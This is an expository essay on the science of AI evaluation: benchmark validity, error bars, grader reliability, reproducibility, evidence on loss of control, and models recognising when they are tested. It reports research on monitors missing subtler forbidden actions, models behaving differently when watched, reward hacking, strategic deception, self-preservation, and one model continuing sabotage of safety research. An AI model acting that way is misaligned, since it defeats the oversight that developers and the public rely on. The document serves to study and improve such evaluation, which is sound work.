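| | Defective drafts | Defects caught | Predicted defects after review | Actual defects after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
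| High-scoring system | 10% | 60% | 1% | 4% |
| Low-scoring system | 30% | 100% | 3% | 0% |

The overall catch rate really is 90%, since reviewers catch 36 of the 40 defects in 100 drafts from each system. But the high-scoring system mostly leaves out rulings, which reviewers miss, and the low-scoring one mostly invents citations, which they notice. The combined prediction gets the ranking backwards. In general, the chance of a final outcome $Z$ given a benchmark score $B$ is

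$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d, B)\,P(D=d \mid B)$$

where $D$ is the state of the draft. The review study supplies only $P(Z \mid D)$. Using it in the formula is safe if the benchmark score carries no further information about how review will go once the state of the draft is known, and nobody had checked that.

The same problem arises in safety testing. A monitor's record with older models is weak evidence of how many attempts at forbidden actions it will miss from a more capable model, if that model makes subtler attempts. For example, a new model might attempt a forbidden action in 1% of tasks, and the monitor might have caught 99% of such attempts by older models. Multiplying the 1% attempt rate by the 1% miss rate gives an estimate of one undetected attempt per 10,000 tasks, which would be too low if the monitor misses more of the new model's attempts.

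### The law firm's alternative

Reynolds's main case is an imaginary law firm in Ontario that wants to use such a product for two kinds of employment question, one about termination clauses and one about periods of notice. Instead of reasoning from the benchmark, the firm tests the whole procedure on its own files, including review by a lawyer. It decides beforehand that it will accept serious defects in at most 3% of finished memos and no citations that lead nowhere. It also repeats the test after slipping irrelevant cases into the search results. Reynolds made up the data to show how different answers can come out of one study:

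| Question and condition | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% limit on the true rate | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Termination, normal search | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | below 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | below 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice, normal search | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | above 5.90% | Rejected |
| Notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | above 8.41% | Rejected |

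The second row has a defect rate of 1%, but 200 memos are too few to rule out a true rate above 3%. Even in the supported case, which had no bad citations in 200 memos, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5% by the rule of three.

The firm can now use the product for termination clauses, under the conditions it tested, without deciding whether the model is good at "legal reasoning". Reynolds calls this *replacement*, because direct evidence takes the place of the longer argument. The study has not confirmed the benchmark, because it tested only one system and so can't show whether systems with higher scores do better.

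Reynolds largely agrees with the objection that this repeats what Kane and others said about test validity decades ago. He says Kane's approach already allows for assumptions about the links between studies, and that his own contribution is a procedure for finding those assumptions when different organisations have produced the studies.

A more serious difficulty is that replacement is possible only when the evaluator can safely observe the outcome. A law firm can read 400 memos, but evaluators have to study the worst harms through harmless substitutes, so they can't avoid the joins that Reynolds worries about.

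### From biology tests to the laboratory

Biological weapons are the clearest example. Leading models outperform experts on written biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus research. Companies and governments worry that such models could enable untrained people to make dangerous viruses. Those people would still have to handle cells and equipment, which written tests don't measure.

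Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that part of the chain directly. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

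The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval is so wide that AI could have cut a novice's chance of success to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The null result is therefore weak evidence that AI has no effect, though it does count against a very large one.

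Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group ($p = 0.059$), and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than a planned test, because they chose the analysis after seeing how few successes the main one had.

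### Why the scores and the trial differ

A biology test measures how well a model answers questions written by experts, whereas novices in the trial had to think of the questions, notice wrong answers, and carry out the procedures by hand. In Reynolds's terms, the object, the conditions and the outcome all changed between the test and the trial. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task, errors that a novice would find harder to spot than an expert would. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if people learn to handle cells better by watching someone do it.

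Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, makes a similar point about narrower tests. Finding errors that someone inserted into a published laboratory procedure doesn't show that a model can help a user work out why a real experiment failed. Batalis, a biochemist, thinks the mistake is to treat the two abilities as the same without further evidence, and doesn't regard the difference as a flaw in the test.

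The trial may also have understated what the models could do. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. More skilled users might have done better with the same models. But the participants who used AI most did no better than the rest in the cell task.

### What the trial leaves open

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and developers have since released much stronger ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating any single trial as evidence only about its combination of model, task and users. That combination changed even within this trial, because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out partway through and participants could switch to them.

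The trial also tested only novices working alone. A trained biologist might gain more from a model, because she could recognise its mistakes, or less, because she already knew the answers. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so participants did not have to equip themselves or organise a whole project. The trial therefore could not have shown whether someone could make a dangerous virus, even if the participants had succeeded. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

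Harm also depends on how many people try. A small increase in the chance of success matters little if almost nobody tries, but it could matter a lot if AI also persuaded more people that they might succeed. The trial gives a hint of this, since the AI group got further in most of the tracked steps, even where few people finished. It couldn't measure whether easier first steps would lead more people to begin, because the researchers recruited and paid every participant.

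For a company deciding whether to release a model, the trial is still better evidence about novices than any written test, because it tested people doing the work. But eight weeks in a laboratory would not have fitted into the 22 days that SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 before its release. A developer that wants such evidence before release has to run the trial with an earlier model and then show that the result also holds for the new one.

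## Whether results can be repeated and built on

A developer who relies on a trial of an earlier model assumes that repeating the trial would give much the same result. This assumption is easier to check for ordinary benchmarks, which take hours to repeat instead of weeks.

A score is an estimate, and fresh questions of the same kind would give a slightly different one. The standard error describes the typical size of that difference. For $n$ independent items marked right or wrong, and an average score of $\bar{s}$, it is

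$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contains the true value about 95% of the time. For a score of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is 1.8 points and the range is plus or minus 3.5 points, so the true score could easily be 77% or 83%. Halving the range takes four times as many items. On CyBench's 40 exercises, a score of 50% has a range of about 15 points either way. The formula fails for a score of 100%, where it gives a range of zero, so a tester has to use the rule of three instead.

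*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) defines the "true" score as what the system would get on a much larger imaginary pool of questions, and treats the benchmark's items as a random draw from that pool. Benchmark designers rarely draw their items at random, so the real uncertainty about how the system would score on other questions is usually larger than the formula suggests.

### Related items and paired comparisons

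The formula also assumes that the items are independent. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several questions at once. Miller corrects for this by letting the questions in a group count together. On a test with many questions, his correction amounts to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

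where $D_c$ adds up how far each score in group $c$ lies above or below the overall average. If scores within a group tend to be above or below average together, these differences build up instead of cancelling out, and the error grows. For an Anthropic model on DROP it grew from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which means that the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

Comparing two models item by item can reduce the margin of error on the difference between their scores. Suppose an old model gets 400 of 500 items right (80%) and a new one gets 420 (84%). From the averages alone, a reader can estimate the improvement at 4 points, plus or minus 4.8, so there may be no real improvement. The full table also shows where the models disagreed. If the new model solved 47 items that the old one missed, and missed 27 that the old one solved, the margin narrows to plus or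 minus 3.4 points and the range no longer includes zero. Readers can't make this comparison when a company publishes only averages. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method from two models to many.

### Ten runs of the same test

A model can also get a different score when it is tested again on the same items. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models on the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token), and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination, so an improvement of two or three points reported from single runs may be luck.

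Setting the temperature to zero did not help. In theory the model then always picks the most probable token, but rounding and the way servers process requests together still cause small differences. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then tried different solutions.

One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% in one harness, with single runs between 31.6% and 37.0%. It solved 52.9% of the issues at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who needs one success, and the lower one to a user who can't check the model's work.

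Running the same 500 issues more times reduces only the error that comes from chance within each run, not the error that comes from which issues are on the test. By the formula above, a single run with a score of 34.4% has a standard error of 2.1 points, while the spread between DeepSWE-preview's runs was 1.5 points. Because the squares of such errors add up, each source accounts for about half of the variance. Small gains also take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, by Bjarnason and colleagues' calculations, detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs and a gain of 1 point about 36.

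A model's overall score can stay nearly the same across runs while its results on individual test points change. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one model gave overall scores with a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others.

### How much the wording matters

Changes that should not matter can also affect a test's score. Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* cites an Anthropic finding that relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1) could change accuracy by about 5 points, and another study in which formatting changed it by up to 76 points.

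Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, had one language model reword benchmark problems and another check that the correct answer stayed the same. The eight models they tested answered an average of about 20 versions of each problem. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, scored 93.4% on the original wording of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. It got 99.2% right in at least one version, but only 38.2% in every version.

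The 38.2% shows that Phi-4 sometimes gets a reworded problem wrong, but it doesn't mean that Phi-4 would score 38% on any one wording of the test. Even a model that answered each version correctly 95% of the time, independently, would get all 21 versions of a problem right only 34% of the time. Thakur and colleagues also find that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, but a model that starts at 93% can gain at most 7 points. They have not compared their automated checks with human judgment, so some "failures" may come from rewordings that changed the problem. When they used other models to write, check and grade the versions, the share of problems that a model got right originally but wrong in some version fell from 46% to as low as 34%, though the order of the models from most to least fragile hardly changed.

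*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) blames much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording on rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if its format is unexpected. Scores and rankings were much more stable when a language model graded the answers. But *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that researchers then have to measure how much the grader's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions.

### Graders that make mistakes

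Agreement between two graders can look better than it is. If 95% of replies are safe, a grader that calls everything safe agrees with a careful human 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The lazy grader has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement is 1.

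Recent studies have produced different results on how good automated graders are. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two language models judged whether a tested model's reasoning and final responses were unsafe. Their agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.71 for the reasoning and 0.74 for the final responses. This was at least as high as the agreement among the humans, though the sample had only 80 examples. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised safety graders with several thousand human labels and found that the graders did only slightly better than chance on average.

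The samples explain much of the difference. The humans in the second study labelled only replies that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, and many of these came from attacks that garble a model's output. This sample leaves out most of the easy cases, so the graders would do better on ordinary replies. It is still the right sample for checking claims about attacks, because researchers count flagged replies as successes. Some attacks try thousands of variations of a request and keep any reply that the grader flags as harmful. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, an attack with 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of appearing to succeed against a model that never gives a harmful reply.

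Language models' accuracy as judges also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than at spotting bad advice in regulated fields such as finance.

A tester who knows a grader's error rates can correct for them. If the grader catches a share $t$ of the real failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the good replies, the true failure rate is

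$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

where $q$ is the rate that the grader reports. A grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good replies would report 14% when the true rate is 5%. But the correction is delicate. If the rate of false alarms were really 12%, the same report of 14% would mean a true rate of 2.6%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into the estimate itself, and observes that most existing pipelines either treat the grader's verdicts as the truth or patch them with rules of thumb.

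### Whether the errors multiply

Tests of agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) can go wrong in several places at once. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that the losses multiply:

$$V_{\text{total}} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

$V_1$ is the validity of the tasks, $V_2$ is how well simulated users represent real ones, and $V_3$ is the quality of the grading. If these were 70%, 80% and 75%, the whole evaluation would keep at most 42% of the valid signal.

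Individual problems with evaluating agents are well documented. In one study that Caban cites, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service. In another, changing the simulated user shifted success rates by up to 9 percentage points. In Caban's own survey, 26 of 55 papers on agent evaluation reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders.

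The case for multiplying the stages' figures together is much weaker. Caban calls it a heuristic, and could not calculate the total for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined because none had a usable figure for grading. Most of them grade with a fixed program, which gives the same result every time even when it is wrong. For example, a program that looks for the word "Paris" will always accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". The figures for the other stages measure different kinds of thing. His task validity of 0.59 for SWE-bench is 1 minus 0.41, but the 41% is how much of a leaderboard changed after extra test cases were added, not the share of tasks that were invalid. Errors in different stages can also overlap or cancel out. The product therefore does not measure validity, though his argument is a good reason to check every stage.

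### Meehl and the findings that faded

Removing all these errors would make results easier to repeat, but it would not make them combine into well-supported theories. The psychologist Paul Meehl explained why in a 1978 paper about "soft" psychology, which includes the study of personality and social behaviour. He observed that theories in these fields were rarely refuted or established. Researchers became excited about a theory, collected mixed results, and eventually lost interest and moved to another.

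Meehl put much of the blame on the way psychologists tested theories. They typically predicted only that two groups would differ, or that one would score higher. In human affairs almost everything is slightly related to everything else, so a large enough study will nearly always find some difference, and a worthless theory has about an even chance of predicting its direction. Better instruments therefore make a weak theory easier to confirm, whereas in physics they make the test harder to pass, because a theory there often predicts a particular number.

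Many AI papers predict only that a new method will beat an old one on a benchmark. With a million items and perfect graders, a tester would almost always find a real difference between the two. That difference would favour the new method half the time, even if its inventors were wrong about why it should work.

For findings to accumulate, later researchers have to be able to use earlier ones without starting again. This requires four conditions:

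1. The object of study stays the same, or researchers know how it has changed.
2. They can link old and new instruments, so that readings from different years can be compared.
3. Independent people can replicate the results.
4. A theory connects the results, so that a finding in one place has consequences for what to expect in another.

### Models that change or disappear

Repeating a result requires a stable model, and AI models often change. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. In the first version of their study, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, but every number on the test was prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor showed that the older model nearly always answered "prime" and the newer one nearly always "not prime", whatever the number. The badly designed test had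 made a change in the model's behaviour look like the loss of an ability.

A company can also withdraw a model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave a few days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model that researchers had used in about a hundred papers. OpenAI kept the model available to researchers after they complained.

Researchers can repeat a test on the same open-weight model because anyone can keep a copy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested only open-weight models, partly because companies update or retire closed ones without notice. However, the most reproducible findings often concern models that are weaker than those whose release is in dispute.

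Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, propose accepting that AI systems change and measuring how they do. Psychologists already model how a pupil's ability grows during a course, and evaluators could likewise estimate an AI system's ability as a path $\theta(t)$ instead of a single value. This would work for a series of versions that a company dates and keeps available, but it is harder if the company changes a product without telling anyone.

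### Benchmarks that wear out

Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics problems. When it came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, so researchers who want to compare the strongest models need a new test.

In June 2026, Epoch AI also published a corrected version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. These changes could not explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%, but they may explain smaller differences between scores from before and after June.

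In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified after auditing 138 of the benchmark's 500 issues, which it chose because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited issues, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original fix may pass a faulty test that rejects other correct solutions, so the highest scores could partly reflect memorization. Later in 2026 OpenAI also withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro.

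Old results can still be useful after a benchmark is replaced if the old and new benchmarks can be linked. Examination boards link tests from different years by reusing some questions or by giving both tests to the same people. The Epoch Capabilities Index similarly links benchmarks using models that were evaluated on several of them. But this is harder when developers withdraw models, because a withdrawn model can't be run on the new benchmark.

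Statistical methods can also find faulty items before they distort many results. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K are faulty, including one where the scoring rejected "$7.00" and accepted "$7". When they removed these items from a comparison of 11 models, DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth place to second and its score rose from 80.9% to 94.6%. Removing items can't explain the whole increase, because the score would have reached only 88.7% even if DeepSeek-R1 had failed every removed item. Either the team also regraded other answers or the published figures contain an error. The faulty items are a real problem, but this change of rank is poor evidence of how much they affect rankings.

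### Who can repeat a result

Rerunning a test on the same computer shows that the test is reliable. Independent replication requires other people who have nothing to gain from the answer, preferably using their own test items and harness. For closed models, this depends on what access the company gives. Researchers can usually pay for access, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that sending harmful material for grading often got the researchers' accounts suspended. Outsiders have even less access to unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and records of real use.

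Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that leading companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and raises the question of how to make the results useful. Access for one evaluator is better than none, but replication would also require that a second evaluator can repeat the first one's tests on the same version of the model. Both would need permission to publish unwelcome results.

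### The evidence on loss of control

Research on loss of control shows how these problems combine. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Some studies bear on several properties, so the paper makes 25 assessments in all.

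Three of the authors rated each study's construct validity, content validity (whether it covers the whole property) and external validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", with the majority deciding each rating. If any rating was "insufficient", they classed the evidence as speculative. If most ratings were cautionary, they called the property "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on the direction of the finding, and if most were reasonable, they called it "highly" so. They then combined the studies of each property and worked out how stricter or more generous raters might have changed the result.

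| Property | Assessments | Stricter raters | Published rating | More generous raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency (acting and planning independently) | 3 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization (learning an unintended goal) | 1 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
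| Persuasion | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing its own circumstances) | 6 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

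Overall, Uuk and colleagues describe loss of control as "weakly plausible", a judgment about the quality and direction of the evidence that doesn't mean loss of control is unlikely. None of the 25 assessments got a "reasonable" rating for external validity, because the experiments mostly used artificial situations. In the studies of self-preservation, for example, the scenario often gave the model a goal it could achieve only through harmful action. External validity may never improve for the most dangerous properties, since nobody can responsibly let a model try to escape in the real world.

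The evidence was also old by the time the assessment appeared. The search for studies ended in August 2025, and the studies cover systems from mid-2025 or earlier. The rating for situational awareness is probably the most out of date, because OpenAI has since reported more signs that its newer models recognise when they are being tested. That rating was already the least robust, because it is the only one whose direction depends on how strict the raters are.

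The two studies of autonomous replication suggest opposite conclusions, but one tested a few complete scenarios and the other tested many separate skills that replication would require. Both could be right, and there is no accepted theory of how the skills combine to settle the question.

The lack of well-developed theory is a wider problem in this research. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The team remarked that a mature science of alignment would have been able to predict this. Uuk and colleagues also repeat a warning from Christopher Summerfield and others that researchers studying scheming by AI systems, like those who studied ape language in the 1970s, risk reading human-like intentions into striking behaviour without a clear theory or strict controls.

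One flaw in the assessment is that a property can't be rated "highly plausible" unless at least one study earns that rating alone, however many weaker studies agree. Strategic deception, with six assessments that found evidence for it and one that found evidence against it, therefore gets the same rating as goal misgeneralization, which has only one assessment. If the six had different weaknesses, their agreement should count for something, because it is less likely that every result has a separate innocent explanation. Some caution about that agreement is still reasonable, because the 19 studies were chosen partly for their influence, which probably favours striking positive results.

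### The case that AI results do accumulate

Defenders of AI evaluation can point out that the field is young. Apollo Research compares it with aviation, where pioneers in the early 1900s mainly tried to keep their aircraft in the air. Informal standards followed between about 1920 and 1950, and statistical safety standards backed by detailed regulation came only after about 1960.

Some results hold up well when people repeat them. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions in six benchmarks and found that most models' scores fell but their ranking stayed largely the same. Testers can also save work by building on old results. Truong and colleagues describe a method that uses earlier responses to choose the most informative questions for each new model, as some university entrance tests do for applicants. Across 22 benchmarks and 172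 models, its estimates came within 2% of the full-benchmark score using 1% to 18% of the questions.

Corrections can also be a sign of a healthy field. Epoch AI and OpenAI found the faults in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified by checking the items, and then made them public. Researchers increasingly share their tools. Thakur and colleagues released their reworded questions and the program that generates them, and *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for comparing models and calculating the proper statistical errors.

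This is good evidence that *methods* accumulate, but weaker evidence that findings do. A ranking is easy to reproduce when the models differ widely in ability, because a much stronger model will score higher on almost any test. Meehl made a similar point about directional predictions. The order of two leading models a point or two apart is much less reliable, and buyers and regulators often care about those models. The aviation comparison is also limited, because an aircraft design can stay in service for decades while engineers learn from its failures.

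Meehl's remedy was to make riskier predictions, which give a number or a narrow range and would probably fail if the theory were wrong. OpenAI's forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave were predictions of this kind. They failed the main test the team had set in advance, but the team published them next to the actual rates, so other researchers can see which categories the forecasts got wrong and by how much.

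## When a system can tell it is being tested

OpenAI's forecasts, like any prediction from a test, assume that the model behaves during the test as it would in ordinary use. This assumption is doubtful if the model can tell the two apart. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness", which doesn't imply that the model is conscious, for three different things. A model may correctly label a transcript as a test when asked. It may write, unprompted, that a task looks like a test. Or it may behave differently because of signs that it is being tested, which is the only one of the three that biases a score.

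Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate $r$ when it recognises a test and at rate $u$ when it does not, and that it takes a share $a$ of test tasks and a share $b$ of real tasks to be tests. If nothing else differs between testing and use, then

$$\text{real rate} - \text{test rate} = (a-b)(u-r)$$

A model might recognise every test and also mistake 5% of real tasks for tests. If it misbehaves 0.1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 1% of the time otherwise, it will misbehave in 0.1% of tests and about 0.96% of real tasks. There is no gap if the model misbehaves equally often whether or not it thinks it is being tested ($u=r$), even if it recognises every test. There is also no gap if it is as likely to take a real task for a test as to recognise an actual test ($a=b$).

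### The comparison with human subjects

Psychologists have a similar problem, called reactivity, in which people change their behaviour because someone is studying them. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compares evaluation awareness with two forms of reactivity. The first, the Hawthorne effect, is named after a factory near Chicago where workers' output seemed to rise in the 1920s and 1930s because researchers were paying attention to them. The second involves demand characteristics, the cues from which people guess what an experimenter wants. Martin Orne, who wrote about them in 1962, gave volunteers stacks of pointless additions and told them to tear up each finished sheet. They carried on for hours, which they would hardly have done for anyone but an experimenter.

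The comparison with human subjects is imperfect. Someone who wears a monitor for months may forget about it, but a model usually starts each conversation afresh and can't get used to the tester. Developers also score a model's behaviour throughout much of its training and reinforce whatever scores well, so the model may have learned to respond to signs of a grader. Its training text may include papers about the tests it will take. However, researchers can experiment on a model in ways they can't with a human volunteer. They can give it the same prompt a thousand times, change one word, or alter its internal activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) in the middle of an answer.

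### How often models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in their study of simulated deployment. They showed transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test or real traffic. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends) and for "metagaming" (reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the work).

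| Transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning states that it is an alignment test | Metagaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

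The detector applied the label 98.9% to 100% of the time across all the ordinary tests, including two not in the table. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms on real traffic came from people who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Simulated deployment starts from real conversations, which brings $a$ close to $b$ in the formula above. Any bias from the system recognizing a test should therefore largely cancel, which is an advantage over ordinary tests.

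In the row for scheming (secretly working against the developer's wishes), the detector recognised all but about one of roughly 10,000 transcripts as tests. By the rule of three, 10,000 trials without a failure would normally put the failure rate below 0.03%. But if a model recognised tests as well as the detector did, and misbehaved only when it did not recognise one, those 10,000 trials would provide about as much evidence as one. This is the worst case, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider whether it is being tested unless asked.

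The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran into the same problem when it tested whether Claude models would sabotage AI safety research. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no unprompted sabotage in 297 scenarios. But every model could reliably tell the scenarios from deployment data when asked, so UK AISI interprets this result cautiously. It also ran a test that started each model partway through an act of sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026, actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

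### Why stated awareness is a poor measure

Developers usually report how often a model's reasoning mentions a test, because a grader can count such statements. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a UK AISI comparison of two Claude models. When the institute asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so someone who saw only the unprompted figures would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

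How often a model appears to recognise a test also depends on what the evaluator can see. In *Value Leakage* (2026), 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning traces showed clear awareness of being tested, but only 2.6% of the summarised versions did. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Low rates like these don't show that the models failed to recognise the test.

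For its *System Card* (2026) on Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to measure unstated awareness from the model's activations. It first removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation. It then used an "activation verbalizer", which turns activations into short English descriptions, and looked for descriptions such as "simulated AI safety evaluation". Signs of awareness appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns, and in most cases the model did not state them. About 29% of conversations contained unstated awareness. In real coding sessions, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed it, so the tool was not flagging awareness indiscriminately.

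The 29% figure is still hard to interpret because nobody knows the tool's error rate. A simpler detector that Anthropic built agreed only weakly with the tool. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports an internal signal in six open-weight models that separated test prompts from real ones, but its correlation with the models' statements about being tested was below 0.19.

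Donnelly and colleagues tried to create cases where researchers could check whether a model thought it was being tested. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for predicting from the model's activations whether the sign would appear. None predicted it reliably, including "activation oracles", which are closely related to Anthropic's tool.

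Their result gives reason to be cautious about Anthropic's figure but does not refute it, because the sign is an imperfect label. Without any extra instructions, the model added it to 91% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and to none on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The sign therefore mostly marks questions that look like exams, while safety testers care more about questions like the harmful requests in HarmBench.

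### Experiments that change awareness

To learn whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to alter that recognition and nothing else. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an early attempt on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

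Anthropic ran a similar experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview. It ran the model on pairs of similar prompts, one in each pair suggesting a test, and used the difference in activations to find a direction that represents testing. Pushing the model's activations away from that direction during simulated conversations modestly increased its misbehaviour. Cooperation with misuse increased the most, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

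An intervention that stops a model from mentioning tests may also disturb its internal signal for refusal, so a drop in refusals doesn't by itself show that the model had been refusing partly because it recognised a test. Feng and colleagues studied this in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. They found the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mention a test and other sentences, and held those neurons at their usual values. Mentions of tests almost vanished and refusals fell. But refusals also fell in responses that never mentioned a test, and the loss of the mentions explained only 4–10% of the drop. When they repeated the intervention without changing the refusal signal, about half of the lost refusals came back, while mentions of tests stayed rare.

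An intervention on "awareness" can weaken refusal directly. This may also have happened with Mythos Preview, since refusal prevents cooperation with misuse. Anthropic compared its results with interventions in unrelated directions, which tests whether any intervention would have disturbed the model but not whether the "awareness" direction overlapped with refusal.

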